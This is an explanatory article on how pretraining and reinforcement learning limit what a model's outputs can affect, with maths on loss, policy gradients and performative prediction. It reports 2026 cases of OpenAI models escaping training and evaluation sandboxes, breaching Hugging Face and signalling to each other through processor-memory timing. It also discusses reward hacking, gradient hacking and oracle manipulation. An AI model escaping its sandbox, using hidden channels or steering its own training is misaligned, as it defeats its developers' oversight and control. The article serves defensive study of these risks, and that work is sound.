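# Sandboxed AI training: how pretraining and reinforcement learning limit what a model's outputs can do, and what changes when weights are released

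## What a model's output can affect during training

Sandboxed training limits what an AI model can affect while developers train it. A sandbox is an isolated environment for running untrusted software. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, need sandboxes because many of these models now train by running code, browsing web pages and operating software, as well as on text. In July and September 2026, models at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached the live internet from environments that should have given them no route to it.

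A language model is a very large calculation that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. To generate a sentence, a program repeatedly picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. The numbers that determine how the calculation turns input into output are the model's weights, and training adjusts them. The generated output is always a string of tokens, which does nothing by itself, so its effects depend on the program or person that receives it.

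Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes afterwards. In RL, the model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

### Three outputs and where they go

Suppose the pretraining text contains the words "the ferry leaves at noon". The training program feeds in the first four words, and the model gives "noon" a probability of, say, 3%. The program calculates the error, called the loss, and shifts the weights slightly so that "noon" would be a little more probable next time. This shift is called a gradient update. The program then discards the prediction, which nobody reads and no computer runs. Even if the most probable next word had completed a command for deleting a hard disk, the program would only have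 calculated a loss and updated the weights.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using RL to train a model on maths problems with known solutions. The model writes out its reasoning and puts a final answer in a fixed format, and a program scores that answer by comparing it with the correct one. The complete attempt is called a rollout, the score is the reward, and whatever produces the score is the grader. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on this kind of training, gives unit tests and exact-match checks as typical graders.

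DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question and judged every answer against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the other 12 score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the update makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. This calculation leaves out DeepSeek's additional reward for correct formatting. If all 16 answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the group's scores don't change the model. Each training step used 32 questions, and therefore 512 answers, so the full run of 10,400 steps used about 5.3 million answers. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose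 from 15.6% to 77.9% during the run. For the maths problems, the change in the model came entirely from text that a program checked.

But the same training run included competition programming, where the grader could compile the model's answer and run it against test cases. The model still only produces tokens, but the grader executes them, so the model's answer determines what code runs during training.

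A model's output can do more when it is a shell command, a line of text that instructs a computer's operating system. Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a software project. The model outputs a command to list the project's files. Surrounding software extracts the command, runs it on a computer and returns the result to the model as an observation. The model then outputs another command, perhaps one that edits a file, and so on until the attempt ends and a set of tests determines the reward. Everything on the receiving side of this exchange is called the environment. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv*, a framework from a company that hosts AI models and datasets, builds environments around three basic calls: "reset" starts a new attempt, "step" carries out one action, and "state" reports the environment's current state. The set of actions an environment accepts, such as the legal moves in a board game,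 is its action space. A shell's action space includes nearly anything a computer can do. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has developers define the action space explicitly in its RL tools.

RL needs variety in what the model tries, because a score can only favour behaviour that occurs. OpenAI's older work on safe exploration illustrated the risk with a factory robot arm that learns by trial and error and may at first flail about near people it could hit. A language model that starts RL after pretraining does not flail in quite that way, but some of its commands will still be wrong, and a few of those will be destructive.

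### What the output can change

There are four places where an output can leave a mark.

| Output | The model's weights | The environment | Outside systems and people | Training data of later models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted word in pretraining | Yes, through the loss | There is none | No | No, the prediction is discarded |
| Maths answer checked by a program | Yes, through the reward | Hardly: the grader records a score | No, unless someone reads the answer and acts on it | Yes, if developers keep it |
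| Shell command | Yes, through the reward | Yes: files, running programs, installed software | Yes, if any route leads out | Yes, if developers keep it |

No sandbox can stop a model's outputs from influencing its weights, because an output that could not influence them would be useless for training. The developer can only choose what that influence depends on.

Changes to the environment build up during a rollout. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which DeepSeek runs its models' commands. On that platform, a file edited or a program installed early in an attempt is still in place for every later command. Real software work depends on this persistence, but it also means that a bad command can spoil the rest of the attempt.

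A model in training can affect outside systems if it has a network connection, or if a flaw gives it one. The case that drew the most attention was the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first saw the intrusion mainly as a security problem and later concluded that the models had resorted to unwanted strategies for solving hard tasks. A model can also affect people during training, because a person who scores its answers or talks to it may act on what it wrote.

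An output saved as training data continues to affect weights after the machine that first handled it has been wiped. After one round of RL, DeepSeek had the model generate many candidate answers, kept the best, and used them as ordinary training text for the next stage. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the resulting set, which also included other material, had about 800,000 samples. DeepSeek also used the large model's reasoning to train several smaller models, which it then published.

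### A working definition

No standard definition of sandboxed training seems to exist. The one used from here on is a working definition, made for the present purpose and taken from no source:

> Training is sandboxed relative to a stated boundary if the model's output can affect anything outside that boundary only through channels that the developer has listed and limited.

Pretraining on stored text uses the model's predictions only to update the model, so limiting their effects takes almost no extra work. When a model has a shell, the developer has to build those limits. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training software-engineering agents, describes sandboxes that block direct outbound traffic by default and leave two channels open, one to the training system and one to a service that supplies software packages. The model can see and unset the settings that direct traffic to that service,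 so the network itself has to enforce the block. Each sandbox also tests the block when it starts by trying to reach addresses that should be unreachable. If any of them responds, the rollout fails immediately.

One way to enforce a sandbox's rules is to force all traffic through a single point. *Airlock* (2026) proposes pairing each agent's virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) with a second one that handles all of its network and storage operations, so that the rules still hold if the model takes over the first machine completely. In the paper's tests, this cut network bandwidth by half or more but had limited effect on typical tasks. Airlock is a research design, and a cluster shared by thousands of jobs is usually somewhat less secure than a design on paper.

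A developer can also list only the channels it knows about. After the July breach, OpenAI cut back its models' connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when the company set its own agents to attack these services, they found weaknesses in almost every one that gave limited forms of internet access. OpenAI had listed those channels but had not limited them well enough. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that other agents in the same exercise passed messages to each other through the timing of shared processor memory, a channel unlikely to appear on a list of network connections. It is much harder to show that no other path exists than to show that a particular path is closed, so the definition is best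 read as a standard that a setup can meet more or less well.

A claim that training is "sandboxed" is of little use unless it specifies what the sandbox is supposed to protect, such as the internet, the rest of the cluster or the grader, because a setup can protect one of these and fail to protect another. Suppose a sandbox has no internet access, and a command inside it writes meaningless data until the disk is full. The command cannot affect the internet, but the sandbox shares its machine with others. On DeepSeek's platform, one machine can host up to 3,200 containers, which are isolated groups of processes that share the host's operating-system kernel. Huang and colleagues list corrupted file systems and exhausted resources among the ways in which agents may disrupt the work running beside them. If the containers share disk space and nothing caps what each one may use, the command can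 stop rollouts in neighbouring containers. Some of those rollouts may then fail their tests because the disk is full, and unless the training software detects this, the false scores will influence the weights.

SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override*, a commentary on the July breach, takes a similar view from a business security perspective. It argues that the boundary must include every system that receives, trusts or acts on an agent's output. This is stricter than only isolating the model, and I think it is the right requirement if "output" includes the files and messages a model leaves for other programs.

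### Two other aims that share the same tools

Developers also isolate machines to stop people from stealing weights. MPost's *OpenAI Unveils Research Infrastructure Architecture For Secure Training Of Advanced AI Models* (2024) describes an architecture whose primary objective was to protect assets such as model weights and algorithms, with controls on who could log in and which approvals sensitive access required. Such controls mostly guard against an intruder or a dishonest employee trying to get in, whereas sandboxed training limits what a model already inside can affect outside. A cluster can do one well without doing the other, although a model that copied its own weights to an outside server would defeat both.

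Isolating a finished product is a separate task from isolating a model in training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI added sandboxes to its toolkit for companies that build agents, partly to keep passwords and other credentials out of the environment where model-written code runs. This protects a customer's files and accounts, including against hostile instructions hidden in a document that the agent reads. A training cluster may use the same kind of container, but RL uses the score of a rollout to update the model, whereas a mishap on a customer's machine does not ordinarily lead to a gradient update.

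### Training, evaluation and deployment

From inside the sandbox, an evaluation can look exactly like RL, because in both the model receives a task, issues commands and gets a score. Huang and colleagues explain that developers use evaluation results to measure the model, without updating its weights. Deployment means using the model, either inside the company or for customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, assigns sandboxes chiefly to the research phase, close monitoring to internal deployment, and protection against misuse to external deployment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, gives one reason for treating research separately, which is that a model in development may not have finished its safety training.

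The 2026 Hugging Face breach began in an evaluation of how well models could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes how the models got out through the infrastructure surrounding the test. No training run was involved, but the breach mattered for training because evaluation and training shared research infrastructure. OpenAI's response covered both. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) lists tighter network restrictions, stronger isolation for untrusted code, and the removal of potentially vulnerable shared services. An evaluation breach is good evidence about the isolation that training also depends on, but weaker evidence about what any particular training reward encourages.

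On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run breached network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), the reward had correctly penalised the behaviour, but the company still decided not to resume training that model.

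## Pretraining, where outputs only change the weights

Before a pretraining run, developers collect a very large body of text, filter it, split it into tokens and store it in chunks, often several thousand tokens long. The run then applies the same short procedure to each batch of chunks in turn.

### One training step

The training program loads a chunk from storage. At every position in the chunk, the model takes in the tokens up to that point and calculates one number for each token in its vocabulary. Researchers call these numbers logits. A logit can be positive or negative, and a higher logit means a more probable next token. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

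pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) ÷ [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The program then looks up the token that comes next in the stored text and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The result, called the cross-entropy loss, is zero if the model gave that token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

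Take the sentence "the ferry leaves at noon" again, and suppose that the vocabulary has only three tokens, "dusk", "noon" and "dawn". After "the ferry leaves at", the model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The stored text continues with "noon", so the loss is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61. To see how the loss depends on each logit, put the softmax formula into the logarithm:

loss = −z(noon) + ln[exp(z(dusk)) + exp(z(noon)) + exp(z(dawn))]

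The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's logit is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the right one. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, (0.7, 0.2 − 1, 0.1) = (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). Raising the logit of "noon" would lower the loss, and raising either of the others would increase it.

If the program could adjust the logits directly, subtracting a tenth of this gradient would change the probabilities to about 0.674, 0.224 and 0.102, and the loss would fall to 1.50. ("Dawn" becomes slightly more probable even though its logit went down, because "dusk" lost much more.) But the logits come out of a long calculation, so the program has to change the weights that the calculation uses. A method called backpropagation works backwards from the logits with the chain rule and finds how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The optimizer, the part of the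 program that makes the changes, then adjusts all the weights together. In its simplest form, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the rule is:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × derivative of the loss with respect to that weight

The learning rate is a small number that sets the step size. The derivative is an average over all positions in the batch, so the ferry sentence contributes only a tiny part of it.

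The program never picks a token during this procedure. "Dusk" was the most probable word, but the program didn't write it anywhere. The model receives "noon" at the next position because that is the word in the stored text, and it would receive "noon" even if it had given that word a probability of one in a billion. To run anything the model wrote, a developer would first have to add code that samples tokens, assembles them into a command or file, and passes the result to another program.

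### Outputs that leave the training step

Some of the work around this step lets the model's output affect more than the weights. Developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and test them by generating text. If a test asks for code and a grader runs it, the developers need the same kind of sandbox as in RL. If an employee reads the samples, the effect of those samples depends on what the employee does next. A strange sample might lead the employee to return to an earlier checkpoint or change the mixture of training text, in which case the model's output has influenced its own training.

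Logs are a narrower channel. A pretraining log consists mostly of numbers, such as the loss at each step, which give a model little means of influencing a reader. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) bases one of its safety proposals on narrow channels. It considers an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions, and assumes that the oracle could manipulate people into releasing it if it were free to write any answer. The proposed "low-bandwidth oracle" can only choose from a short list of answers that its designers believe to be safe. The paper also warns that several answers, each harmless alone, could together form a dangerous message. In principle this applies to logs too, because a log grows for as long as the run lasts. But a model in pretraining receives only stored text, so it would get no feedback on whether a coded message in the loss curve had reached anybody,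 and the risk seems remote compared with that of the next channel.

That channel is synthetic data, which is text that a model wrote and developers use for training. DeepSeek, for example, reused its model's best answers this way. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) describes such data as becoming central to training the most advanced models. Developers can also collect model-written text unintentionally, since people post a lot of it on the public web.

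### Traits carried by model-written text

Developers who train on synthetic data usually check it for errors and unwanted content. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a preference from another model's text even when the text has no visible connection to it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

The experiment uses a teacher model, which has some trait, and a student model, which trains on what the teacher wrote. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the steps in their own repetition of it:

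1. They instruct the teacher to love a certain animal and then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They throw away every continuation that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They take a copy of the same model without the instruction and fine-tune it on 10,000 of the remaining examples. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset.
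4. They put 50 differently worded questions to this student, such as what its favourite animal is.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports the main result from the original experiments. Students of a teacher that preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline did. Cloud and colleagues also fine-tuned teachers to behave in broadly harmful ways. The students picked up that behaviour from lists of numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations.

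Cloud and colleagues offered a partial explanation. If the teacher and the student start from the same weights, a gradient update that makes the student's number lists more like the teacher's also tends to move the student's weights toward the teacher's. The weights that affect number lists also affect answers about animals, so the student also picks up the teacher's preference.

Gisler and colleagues tested whether the effect also occurs in ordinary prose. They had an animal-loving teacher paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects and kept only the paraphrases that a second model scored above 0.95 for faithfulness. Students trained on these paraphrases preferred dolphins 19.1 points more often, and eagles 11.1 points more often, than students of a neutral teacher. The gains for elephants and wolves were between 2 and 3 points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant.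 They then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase sentences that insulted dolphins. Its students still preferred dolphins 18.1 points more often, although their training text described dolphins as vicious and ugly.

Researchers dispute how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues argue that it is a by-product of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computation by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. A setting called rank controls the add-on's size. In their tests, the effect was strongest at middle ranks, weaker at very low and very high ones, and absent when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In one setup, 50.4% of a student model's answers named wolves when the test used the same system prompt as the fine-tuning, compared with 12.9% when there was no system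 prompt.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found otherwise for a small model. They worked mainly with Pythia-160M, which has 160 million weights and no chatbot training, and the preference transferred when they trained every weight with plain SGD. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median gain among those was 35.3 points. When the two models had different starting weights and had read their pretraining text in a different order, 19% of students exceeded every control. Their gains were usually very small, with a median of 0.8 points, although the largest was 61.1.

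The same team tested whether the signal lay in how often each number appeared. They built artificial lists by drawing each number at random, with the same overall frequencies as the teacher's lists and no other pattern. These lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, a different family. So in some models, a good part of the hidden signal is how often the teacher writes each number, which a person reading the lists would not notice.

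These results show that subliminal learning does not need LoRA. They do not contradict the finding that it is fragile in larger chat models, because Tang and colleagues tested much smaller ones. All of this evidence is indirect for pretraining, because every experiment fine-tuned an existing model on data from a single source. None trained a model from scratch on a huge corpus with a small share of teacher-written text, and it is unclear how much of a trait a model would pick up from so small a share.

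In practice, a developer cannot rely on reading the data. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote each piece of text and testing that model for unwanted traits. Hadley and Gultepe suggest looking at the gradients instead. They gave teacher models a trait by adding a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to the models' internal activity. The gradients from the resulting data were correlated with that pattern, which might allow an audit that does not depend on what the text appears to be about.

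### The argument that pretraining is safe

It is tempting to go from "outputs reach only the gradient" straight to "pretraining is safe". Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. The training program uses the model's output only to calculate the loss and its gradient.
2. The gradient changes only the model's weights.
3. The model's output does not influence the text that it trains on.
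4. The model cannot use its output to steer its own updates.
5. If training changes only the weights, and the model cannot steer the changes, then the result is harmless.

Developers can read the code to check the premises about how the program uses the output and the gradient. Apart from bugs, these premises are true of the training step, but not of checkpoint tests, which are part of the run but not of the step.

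Synthetic data is an exception to the claim that outputs don't influence the training text, because earlier models wrote it. The claim can still hold for one model during one run if developers finished collecting the data before the run began. Researchers have also discussed whether a model could steer its own updates, mostly in informal posts.

### Gradient hacking

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimization" for the case in which a trained model is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches for ways to achieve some objective. Training does not explicitly specify this objective, and it may differ from the loss. Evan Hubinger's post *Gradient hacking* considers a model of this kind that understands how its training works and acts so that gradient descent leaves its objective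 alone. Such a model would need no access to files or networks, because it would act through the predictions that pretraining uses to update its weights.

Hubinger's example is a model that checks whether its objective is still intact and performs terribly if it is not. Gradient descent uses an estimate of how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly while all the others stayed the same. Changing the objective would make the model fail and raise the loss, so according to the argument, gradient descent would never make that change.

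A small piece of mathematics shows why this is harder than it sounds. Let g be a weight that stores the objective, and let g₀ be the value that the check protects. Suppose that ordinary prediction would improve if g changed, with a slope of h, and that the check adds a penalty of strength k:

loss = h × g + (k ÷ 2) × (g − g₀)²

At g = g₀ the derivative of the penalty is zero, so the first update moves g as if there were no check. As g moves away, the penalty opposes the change. If k stayed fixed, g would settle h ÷ k away from g₀, and the check would mostly work. But the strength k also comes from weights, which gradient descent adjusts at the same time. The derivative of the loss with respect to k is (g − g₀)² ÷ 2, which is positive whenever g differs from g₀, so every update then makes the check a little weaker until it is gone.

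The same calculation shows that "very hard" is a fairer summary than "impossible". With small steps, k³ falls at a roughly constant rate, so a check that is twice as strong lasts about eight times as long. A strong enough check might outlast the training run. But its strength is limited, because a very steep penalty makes the updates overshoot and the loss spike, which developers would notice. *Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work*, a later post on the simple version of the idea, notes that Hubinger no longer endorses his original example.

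Leo Gao's post *Obstacles to gradient hacking* summarises an attempt by several researchers to design a gradient hacker by hand. Their design had a "malicious" part of the network that was supposed to get better at a hidden objective, and a mechanism that spoiled the model's predictions whenever that part failed to improve. Gradient descent would have to improve the malicious part while leaving the hidden objective and the mechanism untouched, and the mechanism would have to let gradients through so that the malicious part could learn. Every protection the researchers considered had a serious drawback. Multiplying a part's output by zero shields it from all updates, but then the part has no effect on anything. A staircase-shaped function blocks gradients and still lets information through, but it is not obvious that training would produce one or keep it stable. The researchers found no good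 example of a gradient hacker and no proof that gradient hacking is impossible.

One commenter on the post suggested redundancy. If two copies of a circuit each do the job, changing one does not affect the output, so neither should receive a gradient. Gao replied with a short proof. Let C(a, b) be the function that combines the two copies' outputs, and suppose that it is smooth and passes no gradient to either copy when they agree. Then both of its partial derivatives are zero wherever a = b, so C(x, x) has zero derivative everywhere and is constant. This means that two copies that agree can never influence the output. The commenter objected that the proposal did not involve such a combining function, and the exchange did not settle the matter.

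Real training also differs from the textbook version. Programs cap very large gradients, average over many examples whose effects can cancel out, and round very small numbers to zero. A gradient hacker might exploit any of these, but most leave traces. Developers can log how often the cap applies and which weights have stopped changing.

Hubinger's own remedy is to run interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, throughout training instead of only at the end. If a model became deceptive partway through, developers could catch it before it could remove the evidence. This requires tools that use little enough compute to run repeatedly and are good enough to detect deception.

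The premise that a model cannot steer its updates is probably true for pretraining on stored text, though nobody in these exchanges has proved it. The case is weaker for RL, where policy gradient methods update a model according to the rewards for its own attempts, so the training data depends on what the model does.

### Predictions that change the data

A prediction can also influence the data that later training uses, without any hidden objective. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that predicts an applicant is likely to default on a loan and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely. The paper calls a prediction "performative" if it affects the outcome it predicts. In the paper's notation, θ is the model's weights and D(θ) is the data that the world produces once people act on that model. Ordinary supervised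 learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

Their simplest example is a coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model estimates the probability of heads as ½ + θX, where θ is the model's parameter. The real probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the effect of the feature and ε is how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. If μ and ε are both 0.2, coins with X = 1 land heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ.

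- A model that learns from data collected before anyone used predictions sets θ to 0.2 and predicts heads 70% of the time. When people act on this, the real rate becomes 74%.
- The developers retrain on the new data, so the model predicts 74% and the real rate becomes 74.8%. Further rounds settle at 75%, where the prediction and the outcome agree. Perdomo and colleagues call this point performatively stable.
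- The loss is lowest somewhere else, at a prediction of about 83%. The real rate is then only about 77%, so the prediction is wrong. But it has pushed the coin towards heads and made each toss easier to guess, and the average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183.

Retraining does not lead to the 83% prediction, because each round treats its data as given and ignores the possibility of changing them. Pretraining on stored text also treats its data as given. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, by Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, distinguishes updating a model's weights, which leaves the data unchanged, from deploying the model, which changes later data. A pretraining run consists of updates, and deployment happens afterwards.

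Over several generations of models, outputs can influence the training data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a cycle in which a deployed model influences its surroundings, the surroundings produce new data, and developers retrain on those data. For a language model, this could mean that people publish text written with a chatbot's help, or copy its habits, and the next model learns from what they published. The premise that output does not influence the training text is then false, even though each training step works as described. This cycle alone does not teach a model to shape its future data, because something in training has to reward it for doing so.

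Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when that happens. They call a change in the data that an algorithm causes "auto-induced distributional shift". They conclude that supervised learning on independent examples from a fixed source, as in pretraining on stored text, contains no incentive to cause such a shift. They then built a test in which the incentive does exist. A model has to predict two random numbers that average zero, so predicting zero for both gives the smallest expected error at that step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict at the next step, so a model can learn to accept a larger error now for a smaller one later.

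With plain SGD, the models almost never learned the trick. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of some of the best 20%. With large populations, the models often failed the test. SGD uses only the current error, but the selection process compares models' performance after several steps, so models that had made their later steps easier were more likely to be kept. Similarly, in a simulated news recommender, population-based training changed the users' interests faster and further. These settings are tiny and artificial, and the researchers deliberately made a shift possible in them. The results still show that a safe result for the basic training step may not carry over to a larger process that contains it.

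Developers of language models also compare and select models. Choosing between two runs by their loss on a fixed set of test text doesn't reward a model for influencing the world. But choosing between successive deployed models by how much people use them selects for influence on users, whatever the training step does. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review that shares its short title with the paper on loans and coins, makes the related point that a firm with enough power over its users can do well by steering them towards more profitable behaviour as well as by predicting them.

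Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a design to remove the incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies. Their "counterfactual oracle" earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. People usually do read it, but occasionally a random event, called an erasure, hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits to see what happens and scores the answer against that. The reward is I × S, where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S measures the answer's accuracy. An answer that manipulated its readers would therefore earn nothing. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a diagram of causal influences, in which the world that the answer can change has no path to the reward.

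One test of the idea used a small network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company earned a fixed amount. If the prediction was public, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. For example, a company that would have earned 6 on its own earned 7.8 if the public prediction was 6. The network's error fell to zero for the hidden predictions and stayed above zero for the public ones, as the design intends. A network that trained on the public results could instead have settled on a prediction of 10.5 for that company, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. That prediction would have been perfectly accurate, but most of the profit would have come from the prediction itself.

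Pretraining on stored text gets much the same protection without any special design. Nobody reads the prediction, and the text that determines the loss existed before the model made its prediction. The comparison fails when the text comes from people who were already using language models. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if developers respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle's hidden answer may describe a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Similarly, a model trained on recent web text learns to predict a world in which people read the output of models much like itself.

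### What training leaves in the weights

The premise that the resulting model is harmless is false, whatever one thinks of gradient hacking or performative prediction. To reach low loss on text that contains shell commands, a model has to learn to predict them, and a model that can predict commands can write them. A predicted command for deleting a hard disk deletes nothing during pretraining, but afterwards anyone with access to the weights can write a short program that runs the model's output in a shell. Developers can leave some dangerous material out of the training text, but a model that is useful for programming has to learn what commands do.

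Armstrong and O'Rourke make the equivalent point about oracles. Even a perfectly boxed AI can affect the world through its answers, because people ask questions in order to act on the answers. Pretraining avoids this only while nobody uses the model's outputs. Its setup limits the consequences of those outputs during training, but not what the trained model can do later, when a person or program receives them. In RL, a program may receive and act on outputs before training ends.

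## Restricted action spaces in reinforcement learning

Researchers usually describe RL as a Markov decision process, in which the next situation depends only on the current one and on the action taken. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, define it with five parts:

- a set of states S, the situations that the environment can be in
- an initial state
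- a set of actions A
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), the score for that step

The model chooses actions according to its policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with later rewards counting slightly less.

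In a bug-fixing task, the state includes every file and running program on the machine, an action is a command, the transition is how the computer responds, and the reward might be 1 if the tests pass at the end. The model receives only the text its commands print, so *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats such tasks as partially observable.

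For a language model, "action" can mean a single token or a larger step, such as a tool call. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) defines the state as the text so far and the action as the next token, with zero reward until the response is complete. Zhang and colleagues also count whole tool calls and moves as actions, and they separate these from ordinary text, which does not alter the environment. Both meanings matter here because training adjusts token probabilities, while developers restrict whole commands.

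### The policy gradient

Unlike pretraining, where the text already contains the correct token, reinforcement learning has no correct action written down in advance. The grader can score a result only after the model has sampled an action and the environment has carried it out, so any damage the action causes occurs before it is scored.

The oldest rule for turning scores into weight changes is called REINFORCE. In words, it makes an action more likely if it earned more than expected and less likely if it earned less. In symbols:

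gradient of expected reward = average over attempts of [(R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here R is the reward, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward in that state. The symbol ∇ denotes the derivatives with respect to all the weights, so ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that increases the probability of action a fastest. The advantage, R − b, determines how far the weights move in that direction, and they move the opposite way if it is negative.

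Softmax makes the effect on the logits simple. If the chosen action had probability p, the derivative of log p with respect to its own logit is 1 − p. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives the resulting updates:

change in the chosen action's logit = learning rate × (1 − p) × (R − b)

change in another action's logit = −learning rate × q × (R − b), where q is that action's probability

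Suppose an action has probability 0.01 and earns a reward of 1 against a baseline of 0.1. The gradient on its logit is 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89. If 99 equally likely alternatives share the remaining probability, and the program adjusts the logits directly with a learning rate of 1, this single success raises the action's probability from 1% to about 2.4%. Real updates are much smaller, but the proportions hold. An action that already had probability 0.9 would get a gradient of only 0.09 for the same reward, so a success with the rare action has about ten times the effect on its logit.

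Pretraining pushes just as hard on a rare token, since the derivative for a correct token with probability 0.01 is also 0.99 in size. But pretraining applies that push every time the token appears in the text, whereas RL applies it only when the model tries the action. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) proves that the push on an action's logit, averaged over all attempts, is the action's probability times its advantage. In the example this is only 0.009, if the baseline equals the policy's average reward. There is a 37% chance that 100 attempts never include the action.

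DeepSeek's method of comparing 16 answers gives even more weight to rare successes. Each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 when 4 of the 16 are right, and about +3.87 when only one is.

The formula doesn't account for how an action earned its reward. If the lucky try exploited a mistake in the task, the update reinforces the exploit, which is how reward hacking can start. When the only reward comes at the end, a simple version of the method gives every token in the rollout the same advantage, so a careless command in an otherwise successful attempt also becomes more likely. Over many rollouts, these accidental effects tend to cancel out unless the command raises the score.

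### Size and reach

The size of an action space is the number of actions in it. Its reach is what those actions can affect, which is largely unrelated to its size.

An Atari 2600 joystick has three positions on each axis and one button, so a model that plays Atari games through *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 actions. In Go, a player chooses from at most 361 points on the board. During training, both sets of actions affect only a simulator, so the worst outcome is a lost game. Developers can also shrink an action space without limiting what the model can do in the game. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) notes that Atari software usually drops joystick positions that have the same effect as others, which leaves 8 actions in the game Phoenix.

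A language model's action space is far larger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers of 20 tokens. If a program just compares the answer with a stored solution, the answer can only change a score. But if the machine runs the output as a shell command, four or five tokens can delete a project or, with a network connection, contact a remote server.

*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) defines a language model's actions as a subset of all the text it could produce. For safety, the developer has to choose that subset according to how much the actions can affect. Removing millions of harmless strings does not improve safety if one command with far-reaching effects remains.

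### From text to a permitted action

Unlike an Atari agent, which can only choose from the joystick's actions, a language model can write the name of any tool, including one that does not exist. Software therefore has to check what the model writes before running anything.

Suppose that a model may use one tool, "search_documents", which takes a text query and a maximum number of results between 1 and 10. A call goes through these steps:

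1. The model writes the tool's name and arguments in a fixed format. In the training setup of *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), a special marker stops the model's writing at this point, and software sends the call to a separate sandbox service.
2. A parser extracts the name and arguments. If it cannot read them, the call fails.
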